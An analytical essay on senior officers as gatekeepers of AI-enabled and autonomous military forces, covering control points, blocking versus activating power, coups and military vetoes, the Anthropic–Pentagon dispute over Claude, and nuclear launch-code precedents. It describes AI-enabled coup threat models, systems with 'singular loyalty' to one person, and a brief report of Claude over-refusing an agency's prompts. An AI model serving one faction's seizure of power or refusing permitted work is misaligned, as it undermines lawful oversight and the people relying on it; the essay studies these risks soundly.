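# Senior officers as gatekeepers of AI-enabled forces and the risk of a military veto

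## Why rulers depend on officers, and why that dependence is dangerous

A ruler commands an army only through other people. A president or prime minister decides to use force, senior officers plan the operation, their subordinates turn the plan into tasks, and soldiers, sailors and air crews carry them out. Scholars of civil–military relations, who study how governments and armed forces share authority over the use of force, have mostly asked how to keep armed forces both effective and obedient. As armed forces hand more of the work to AI systems and autonomous weapons, researchers on AI risk have begun to ask about the people who remain in the chain of command. Senior officers who control the keys, authorization codes and deployment approvals for an AI-enabled force could block a ruler's unlawful order, but they could also use that control to dictate policy or seize power.

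### How an order becomes an act

Most orders start out too general to carry out directly. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) gives the example of an order to capture and hold an island. Officers at each level break it into smaller orders, until someone at the bottom has to steer one ship to a set of coordinates, prepare a landing craft or engage a particular target. The ruler controls the force only because people at every level recognise the authority of the level above and translate its orders faithfully.

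An officer can question an order that does not fit what the unit sees on the ground, deliberately delay a reckless one, or refuse outright. Torges treats this limited independence as a safeguard, because an error or crime by someone high in the chain of command does not automatically spread to everyone below.

The duty to refuse outright is narrow. In the United States it rests partly on the case of Lt. William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted for his part in the 1968 My Lai massacre of Vietnamese civilians. Following orders is no defence for a subordinate if anyone with common sense would have recognised the order as illegal. Officers therefore learn to refuse orders to fire on noncombatants or to give no quarter. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, points out that military doctrine has no comparable rule for lawful orders that form part of a pattern harmful to the constitution,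 such as a deployment that a statute's wording permits but legislators never intended. For such orders, Shulkitas recommends a written objection, copied to an inspector general, while the authorized decision-maker keeps control of execution. An officer who refused every lawful order they thought corrosive would place military judgment above the elected government.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders restrains rulers even when nobody refuses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, makes this point about armies, police and intelligence services. A government that needs these people cannot antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because otherwise whole organisations, or individuals within them, may refuse to cooperate.

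### Civilian control and three ways to lose it

Civilian control means that legitimate political authorities decide policy and the military carries it out. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes it as a two-step delegation in which the public delegates authority to a government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Civilians remain in charge even where officers know more than they do. For example, President Joe Biden overruled senior military leaders when he withdrew US forces from Afghanistan in August 2021. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, cites the withdrawal as the most notable of several policy disputes that commanders lost under Biden.

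Scholars have long disagreed about how much discretion officers should have within this arrangement. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), wanted separate spheres, with civilians deferring to officers on the use of force and officers deferring to civilians on politics and strategy. Morris Janowitz replied in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that military decisions are inherently political and that the two groups should make them together. Approval to deploy an autonomous weapon is hard to place in Huntington's scheme because it involves both a technical judgment about whether the system works and a political one about where and against whom a state may use it.

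A coup is an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting ruler. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) recounts how President Milton Obote of Uganda grew afraid of General Idi Amin and demoted him. Amin overthrew Obote in a coup in 1971.

In an executive takeover, a sitting ruler removes the legal limits on his or her own power. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the researcher calls this an "executive coup" and says it is normally more gradual than a military one. The ruler already has legitimacy, and wears down the courts and other checks until none remain. But some cases are abrupt. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the constitution in a single night in April 1992, with the army's support. An executive takeover can need willing officers as much as a military coup does, so their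 consent matters to anyone who wants to prevent one.

The least visible of the three is the military veto, the armed forces' standing ability to stop government decisions they oppose, including lawful ones. The ruler stays in office, and the officers need not break any law. Myanmar's 2008 constitution gave serving officers a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of the votes for major amendments, so an elected government could not change the army's constitutional position without the army's agreement. Few armies have a written veto like this. The political scientist Milan Svolik, whose work McMahon and Slantchev discuss, argues that militaries use their coercive power to demand favourable policies, and that coups can follow when they believe the ruler has broken the bargain. On that account, the military's veto rests on the threat that it will stage a coup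 if the ruler refuses its demands.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) describes a version of it as the central concern of civil–military relations theory, which is how to have a military that can protect a society but is obedient enough, and of the right size, not to threaten it. McMahon and Slantchev describe a broader danger than overthrow, that a strong guardian can impose its own preferences on the polity. This danger includes a military veto as well as a coup.

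A ruler facing this dilemma can build the force and accept that it may turn against him or her, or can keep it weak, or do without it as Costa Rica does, and remain exposed to the threats it would have guarded against. Most governments build the force and then try to make a coup harder by appointing loyalists, carrying out purges or creating rival units. Scholars call these measures coup-proofing.

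Rulers have good reason to fear coups. Coups caused more than two thirds of unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures that McMahon and Slantchev take from Svolik. The 260 coups between 1919 and 2004 made up nearly 9% of all leadership changes in that period, including those caused by elections and deaths in office.

The United States faced this problem before its Constitution was written. In March 1783, anonymous letters circulated among unpaid officers of the Continental Army at Newburgh, New York, urging them to defy Congress. George Washington came to their meeting, read them a letter from a member of Congress and left. According to ACOUP's *The American Civil-Military Relationship* (2025), an essay on a historian's blog, the conspiracy then collapsed almost at once, and the officers passed a resolution affirming their "unshaken confidence"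 in Congress. It collapsed largely because of Washington's standing with his men. The framers of the Constitution did not want to rely on a commander's standing again, and they divided authority over the military between the president and Congress.

Some scholars dispute the dilemma as usually stated. McMahon and Slantchev themselves argue, from a formal model, that the danger comes less from a strong army than from a ruler's uncertainty about the threats the army must face. Brooks objects to the whole field's assumption that the military has a near-monopoly on mass coercion, which Brooks thinks is no longer true, if it ever was. Brooks's leading example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the small team under Elon Musk that took control of US federal payroll, personnel and data systems in early 2025 and within weeks had put thousands of officials on leave without using soldiers.

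Brooks argues persuasively that people who command no troops can coerce a democracy, but this does not show that command of troops has become less dangerous. If anything, the example suggests that whoever controls a few computer systems can now do what once required a large organisation's cooperation, and armies are acquiring such systems.

### What AI changes

AI software already does a great deal of staff work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The tempo was more than double that of the first phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many analysts and junior officers used to draw up target lists, and any of them might have questioned an entry.

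Torges describes the same replacement in combat units. With "loyal wingman" drones, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous ones, which replace human pilots who could have hesitated or refused. A drone mothership goes further and replaces the coordinating officer too. A human sets only a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and the mothership divides the work among a swarm. In principle, this process could continue until a single person commanded a wholly autonomous force that would faithfully break down and carry out whatever that person wanted.

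No army is close to that extreme, but Torges argues that the danger grows well before it, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. Competition pushes states toward such concentrated control even if nobody intends it, because once one state automates, its rivals may feel they have to match it. Autonomy also tends to be most useful where the human ability to refuse is hardest to preserve. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the example of a battlefield where the enemy has cut communications. A weapon that can fight without a link to its operator is valuable there, but the operator can't call it off.

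As this happens, human judgment moves to an earlier point. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, sets out levels of autonomy and places human authority "upstream", in design and authorization, once systems select and execute actions within a defined mission. A control point is any step that must be complete before an AI-enabled force acts, such as a key, a code, a deployment approval or a software update. The gatekeeper is the person or body whose consent the step requires. An infantry division has thousands of gatekeepers in this sense, most of them privates, and one refusal changes little. An autonomous force of equal strength might have five, so a single refusal could stop the whole force from moving.

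This reasoning assumes that the machines obey. Torges makes that assumption for the sake of argument, and later discusses systems that would refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Such refusals would restore some of the resistance that automation removes, provided that nobody at the top could switch them off. Few rules require anything like this. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, no regulation specifically covers general-purpose AI systems in the military at present, although they could ultimately command entire battalions.

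### Stopping a force and starting one

Whether a gatekeeper protects or endangers a constitution depends heavily on whether they have the power to block (to stop a force from acting by withholding consent) or the power to activate (to make a force act without anyone else's consent).

If a fleet of armed drones needs launch codes from both the chief of the defence staff and the president, either can ground the fleet but neither can launch it alone. If the chief's code is enough by itself, the chief can both launch and ground the fleet, and the president can do neither. If an engineer adds a way for the president to launch alone, the chief's code no longer restrains anyone, even if it still appears in the regulations. The statement "a senior officer must approve deployment" fits the first two designs equally well.

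Brooks gives a real example of blocking power held by a civilian. Musk declined to provide Starlink satellite internet in Crimea, which kept Ukrainian forces from using it in a planned attack on a Russian-controlled target. This let him hinder the operation, though he had no power to order one.

In a traditional army, no one can put the force into action entirely alone. A general who plans a coup has to win over colonels, who have to win over their captains, and anyone approached might expose the plot. Automation can remove the need to recruit subordinates, both for the general and for a ruler who acquires AI systems with singular loyalty, meaning systems built to obey one person or a small group above law and office.

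Officers who can only block the use of force are less dangerous than officers who can also order it, because they cannot send drones to the presidential palace. But they can still leave a lawful government undefended when someone else attacks it. They can also hint that their future cooperation depends on the budget, and if this practice lasts, it amounts to a military veto.

Would control by top commanders restrain rulers more than the need for consent from thousands of individual soldiers does now? Torges thinks a rule requiring more than one party to approve the force's use could check orders from the top, but expects resistance because the commander it constrains typically has to agree to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave any room for human disobedience.

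The same control may make the military more likely to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists military officials among the most likely leaders of a coup that relies on AI. Torges also warns that insiders could use their control of an automated network to stage a military coup. The fewer people the network needs, the fewer an insider would have to persuade.

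## Who controls an AI-enabled force, from the order to the machine

Suppose a president orders the armed forces to destroy mobile missile launchers in a coastal district with a swarm of armed drones that can find and strike targets on their own. Before the order arrives, people have bought the drones and the AI model that runs them, tested them, approved them for use, updated their software and connected them to data. A commander then has to authorize the mission, planners have to enter the area and the permitted targets, and signals staff have to keep the encrypted links open. Someone should also be able to call the drones back.

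Each of these steps is a control point. The holders listed are American because the United States publishes a good deal about its arrangements. The speeds and substitutes are rough judgements, not official figures.

| Control point | Who holds it in the United States | Power it gives | How fast a refusal takes effect | What could replace the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier and model | Pentagon buyers and the company | Block | Months | A rival supplier, or a model built in-house |
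| Testing and approval for fielding | Testers, civilian under secretaries, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Block | At once for a new weapon; no effect on one already in service | A waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Software updates | Programme offices and contractors | Block; also activate, if an update can change whom the machine obeys | Weeks or months, since the old version still runs | Another contractor |
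| Computing and data | Cloud companies, network operators, intelligence agencies | Block | Seconds for a live feed; little effect on a drone that computes on board | A second provider, or on-board processing |
| Mission authorization | President, defense secretary, commander | Block; also activate, if nobody further down has to consent | At once | A deputy or a new commander |
| Limits on area and target | Planners, lawyers, operators | Block whatever falls outside the limits | Before launch | Anyone else with access to the planning software |
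| Encrypted command links | Staff who issue and load the keys | Block | Seconds to hours | New keys, or drones that need no link |
| Recall and shutdown | Operators and their commander | Block | Seconds while the link holds; otherwise not at all | A second control station |

Most of these control points only give people the power to block the force's use. Authorizing missions gives a commander the power to activate the force only when the commander's subordinates are gone or can no longer refuse.

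### Before the order

The Pentagon has been centralizing its management of drones. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a direct-reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Such an office can influence which drones the force owns, but that does not give it the power to launch them.

Published rules most plainly require a senior officer's consent when a weapon is approved for fielding. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012, and its latest published text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass a senior review as well as the ordinary weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development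 begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The Vice Chairman is the only serving officer among them and must consent at both stages.

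This power to block is real but narrow. It applies to a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. The Vice Chairman commands no forces, and the review gives that officer no say in who gets attacked. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, a civilian, may also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

It is unclear how often the review has stopped a programme. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense, a trade news site, quoted a Pentagon statement that no programme had yet had to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or those that were had received waivers. The department has disclosed little since about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

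The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. One stated aim, quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the January 2023 version still seems to be in force.

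The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 has a provision on autonomous weapons waivers, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. It also creates a steering committee to prepare the department for more advanced AI, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman. The Vice Chairman can refuse to approve a weapon when it is reviewed, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the review.

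Software keeps changing after approval. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" from the Pentagon's chief information officer has been in effect since 8 September. A contractor who withholds an update will rarely stop a mission that day. An update that is installed is a greater danger, because it could change the list of people whose commands the drones accept and so let someone activate them without any officer's consent.

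Access to computing and data matters most for systems that stay at headquarters. A targeting system that relies on cloud servers and live intelligence stops almost immediately if the host cuts it off. Elon Musk blocked access in a similar way when he refused to provide Starlink in Crimea. A drone that processes images on board needs far less of this access once it is in the air. Suppliers' freedom to refuse also varies by country. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* points out that Chinese law compels domestic companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, so a Chinese supplier would probably have little room to impose its own terms.

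### From authorization to the target

In the United States, an operational order passes from the president through the defense secretary to a combatant commander, the four-star officer in charge of a region or function. The commander can refuse the order or delay it as soon as it arrives. The commander's staff turns the order into a plan, and AI now does part of that work.

In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drew up courses of action in less than a minute, with a 97% viability rating. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, add that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, that the exercise was a two-week sprint, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. They also describe two systems in service. Agent Network, which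 the Pentagon launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but leaves target selection to people. ChatGPT Mil, which the department added to its AI platform in August, helps with planning and logistics documents.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people will "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). This official assurance doesn't cover how carefully they check each target. The number of people approving targets matters as much as the rule that a person must approve them. Maven ranked about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. At that rate, a single officer working round the clock would have less than a minute and a half per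 target, while twenty officers sharing the work would each have nearly half an hour.

Richards and Arrington want to use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. They warn that cutting too many staff creates single points of failure. They are concerned about resilience in combat, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might question an unlawful order.

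Before launch, planners enter the limits of the drones' mission, such as a boundary on the map, a time window and a list of target types. A military lawyer who gets one target type removed from the list has narrowed the president's order without refusing it. Anyone with permission to edit the limits can also widen them, and the drones will follow the new limits whether or not a lawyer has seen them.

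### Links, recall and shutdown

Drones with encrypted command links accept a command only if it is authenticated with a valid cryptographic key, and the staff who issue the keys can withhold or revoke them. This comes closest to the popular picture of officers holding codes. But a valid key generally shows only that a command came from an approved terminal, not that a particular officer agreed to it, unless the system is designed to require that officer's approval as well.

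A recall order can only block an action. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI include "governability", which the Belfer Center explains as a requirement to identify unintended consequences and build in ways to deactivate a system. Deactivation can take seconds over a working link, but if a drone is built to fight without one, an officer who wants to refuse has to do so before launch.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

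In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and two federal courts examined how much power the company had over the military's use of its language model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts.

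In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security.

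Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The war with Iran began on 28 February, so Central Command was using Claude, through Maven, to rank targets within about a day or two of the president's order.

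In a four-page memorandum setting out the government's case, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this demand to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders allegedly said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. The memorandum also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports linked the episode to the January raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

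Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more broadly that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when missions depend on it and it reserves control over lawful uses. This applies the principle of civilian control to a company. The principle holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two prohibitions, because another supplier might prohibit something that a lawful government badly needs.

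Anthropic answered largely on technical grounds. Once it has delivered a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its two prohibitions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic updates Claude by training a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. Amodei also wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

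The courts split, partly because Hegseth had used two different statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the narrower statute. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before the designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The court's evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, which said of the contract they were still negotiating, "I think we are very close here."

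A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motive is irrelevant. It answered the argument that the company has no kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

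The majority's reasoning is hard to confine to one company, since every developer shapes its models by training them. The trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors in general less certain of their position. Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in November, and the exclusion remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

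Whatever the courts decide, the limits of the supplier's power are fairly clear from the evidence. Anthropic could refuse a contract and decide how its next model would behave, but it could not order a strike or stop one in progress. A refusal by contract was slow to take effect, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A refusal trained into the model would take effect immediately. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

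Anthropic was also replaceable, at least in principle. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose making suppliers easier to replace. The state would own the layer of software that assigns tasks to models, applies the rules of use, keeps the logs and requires human approval, so it could swap out any supplier's model. They also propose asking of every system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental support. It would also shift the gatekeeping to whoever ran the state's layer. That person could block every model at once, and in an army might well be a senior officer.

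### How concentrated control is today

No public source shows generals holding personal codes for an autonomous army, as some officials do for nuclear weapons. Most systems still depend on many people. Even an uncrewed aircraft needs people to arm it, fuel it and maintain its links, and the analysts and planners around it still do much of the work. In February a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The retired general David Petraeus expects AI staff officers and early networks that direct other autonomous systems by 2030, TechSpot reported.

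The clearest step towards concentrating control is a US plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that, without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned systems with industry, and the memo does not settle whether the commander would also direct them in battle. If the commander did, one officer would have a say in which drones the force buys, who learns to operate them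 and when they fly.

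## What nuclear launch codes show about officers as gatekeepers

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a force locked behind codes. The states that own them have relied on code locks and paired keys for about sixty years. Historians, prosecutors and legislators have studied several crises in which people near the controls distrusted the ruler, or the people who claimed to be in charge. Much of the detail is still secret. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody knows how officers would treat a launch order they thought was unlawful.

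### Locks, keys and the always/never problem

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first models were little more than combination locks on the firing circuit. Later ones encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, so a thief who cuts out the lock still can't use the weapon.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and at least two authorized people must take part in every critical step. Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the US arsenal, have two-officer crews. Each officer can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes. Both must then turn their launch keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both.

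A code lock gives power over a nuclear weapon's use to whoever holds the code, who may be thousands of kilometres away. The two-person rule applies to the officers at the weapon, each of whom can block a launch but cannot carry one out alone.

Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a US Senate committee that this "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command, because measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. If a president gives commanders advance permission to fire, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but a commander confused in battle is more likely to fire by mistake. If only the president can release the weapons, an enemy who strikes the capital first might disarm the country.

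The same scholar had earlier distinguished two ways of striking the balance. Under assertive control, civilian leaders control the means of using the weapons, for instance by holding the codes. Under delegative control, commanders have the weapons and everything they need to fire them, and civilians rely on orders and trust. Many governments mix the two. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis develops, because they cannot risk a force that fails when they need it most. The distinction assumes that civilians govern, which is doubtful in Pakistan, where the army largely runs the strategic command.

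On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop another atomic bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to that note and to President Harry Truman's wish to restrain his generals. Truman said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. The weapons had no locks then, so he kept them in the custody of a civilian commission.

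President Dwight Eisenhower gave some of this control away. From 1956 air defence forces could use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the permissions in 1968, but some remained. On his first day in office, 9 August 1974, Gerald Ford put into effect emergency instructions dating from Eisenhower's time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992, Knight-Boyle finds, and until 1997 crews of US missile submarines could still physically launch their missiles if they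 lost contact with the national leadership.

### Who could stop a president's order

Only the president may order a US nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor any officer has to agree. Military leaders can advise against a strike, but the Congressional Research Service explains that they must transmit and carry out the order if the president goes ahead.

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president picks an option and contacts a command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon. A card called the "biscuit" has a code that proves the caller is the president but does not unlock any weapons. Staff at the command centre turn the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that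 unlock the missiles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they could send it within a minute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that some analysts put the number of separate systems behind this process at about 250, on the ground, in the air and in space.

Missile crews have little power to stop a launch. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. Each crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough, so six officers could refuse and the missiles would still fly. Under this kind of threshold rule, an order takes effect once a set number of key holders approve it. The low threshold keeps the missiles usable if an enemy destroys some of the control centres, but it makes refusal by one crew almost pointless. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part in a launch.

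Crews also know too little to judge an order. Underground or under water, they usually cannot tell why it came or whether an attack is under way, and their training lets them presume that an order from the proper authority is lawful. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to object. The nuclear force may therefore already have about as few effective gatekeepers as a heavily automated army would.

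These officers have the same narrow duty to refuse unlawful orders as any other officers. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected launch order should ask for more information rather than answer "no". The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

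The officers' power is mostly the power to delay. That matters a good deal if a president orders a strike outside a crisis, but much less when missiles are on their way and the president has under ten minutes to decide. War also makes an order easier to justify. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that there is little protection against a president who behaves erratically in wartime. On Weaver's reading, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if the president could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

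Officers have more influence long before any crisis. Military planners choose targets and match weapons to them, lawyers check the plans, and the president usually sees only the resulting options. A president can ask for a new option, but that also goes through planners and lawyers. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* treats the concessions presidents may make to military expertise as a sign that civilian control is precarious, even where one civilian has sole legal authority to order a launch.

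Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, is confident that trained officers would refuse an illegal request to launch nuclear weapons. The president cannot launch them personally, Kurtz argues, and so is in effect asking the military to start a nuclear war. Kurtz doubts that fear of dismissal would deter officers from refusing and points to senior officials who resigned under President Donald Trump, including Defense Secretary James Mattis. But someone who resigns leaves the control point to a successor, and a president can keep dismissing people until one complies. Kurtz answers that news of the first dismissal would spread and the crisis would cool, which might happen over days but hardly within minutes.

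Senator Ed Markey took the opposite view in 2017, saying that the country should not trust generals to check the president. He wants Congress to approve any first strike. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) defends a sole commander, quoting Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that directing a war calls for "a single hand". Neither Markey nor the institute would give officers a general veto.

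### Britain's submarines

Britain has relied more heavily on its officers' obedience. Only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister has chosen, may authorize a nuclear strike. But the crews of British missile submarines have been able to fire without a code from the prime minister, because the missiles have no lock that requires one. If an attack destroyed London, a submarine might be the only British force left, and it could not fire if it needed a code that no one was alive to send. Each prime minister leaves a handwritten letter with instructions for that case in a safe on board.

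A captain still cannot launch alone, because several members of the crew have to act together. But as a group they are physically able to activate the weapons or block their use, and only law, training and the letter govern when they do either. This is a clear case of delegative control. Britain has used it for decades, as the United States did on its own submarines until 1997, and no crew is known to have abused it.

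### Schlesinger and Nixon, 1974

In the last weeks before President Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check White House orders with him. Accounts differ on what this covered. Knight-Boyle describes an instruction to seek approval from Schlesinger or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear launch order. The writer Blaine Taylor quotes Schlesinger as saying that in July 1974 he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that every White House order had to come to Schlesinger "immediately upon receipt". TIME's retelling of the reporter Seymour Hersh's work also includes the worry that Nixon might refuse to leave office and call on troops to surround Washington.

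Nearly all of this comes from Schlesinger. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that no document and no other official supports the story. Brown did send commanders a message on 8 August asking for more vigilance, but the two messages sent in Schlesinger's name the next day were routine statements of support for Ford. General Bruce Palmer, who led the Readiness Command in Florida, found Schlesinger's message insulting because officers needed no reminder of civilian supremacy.

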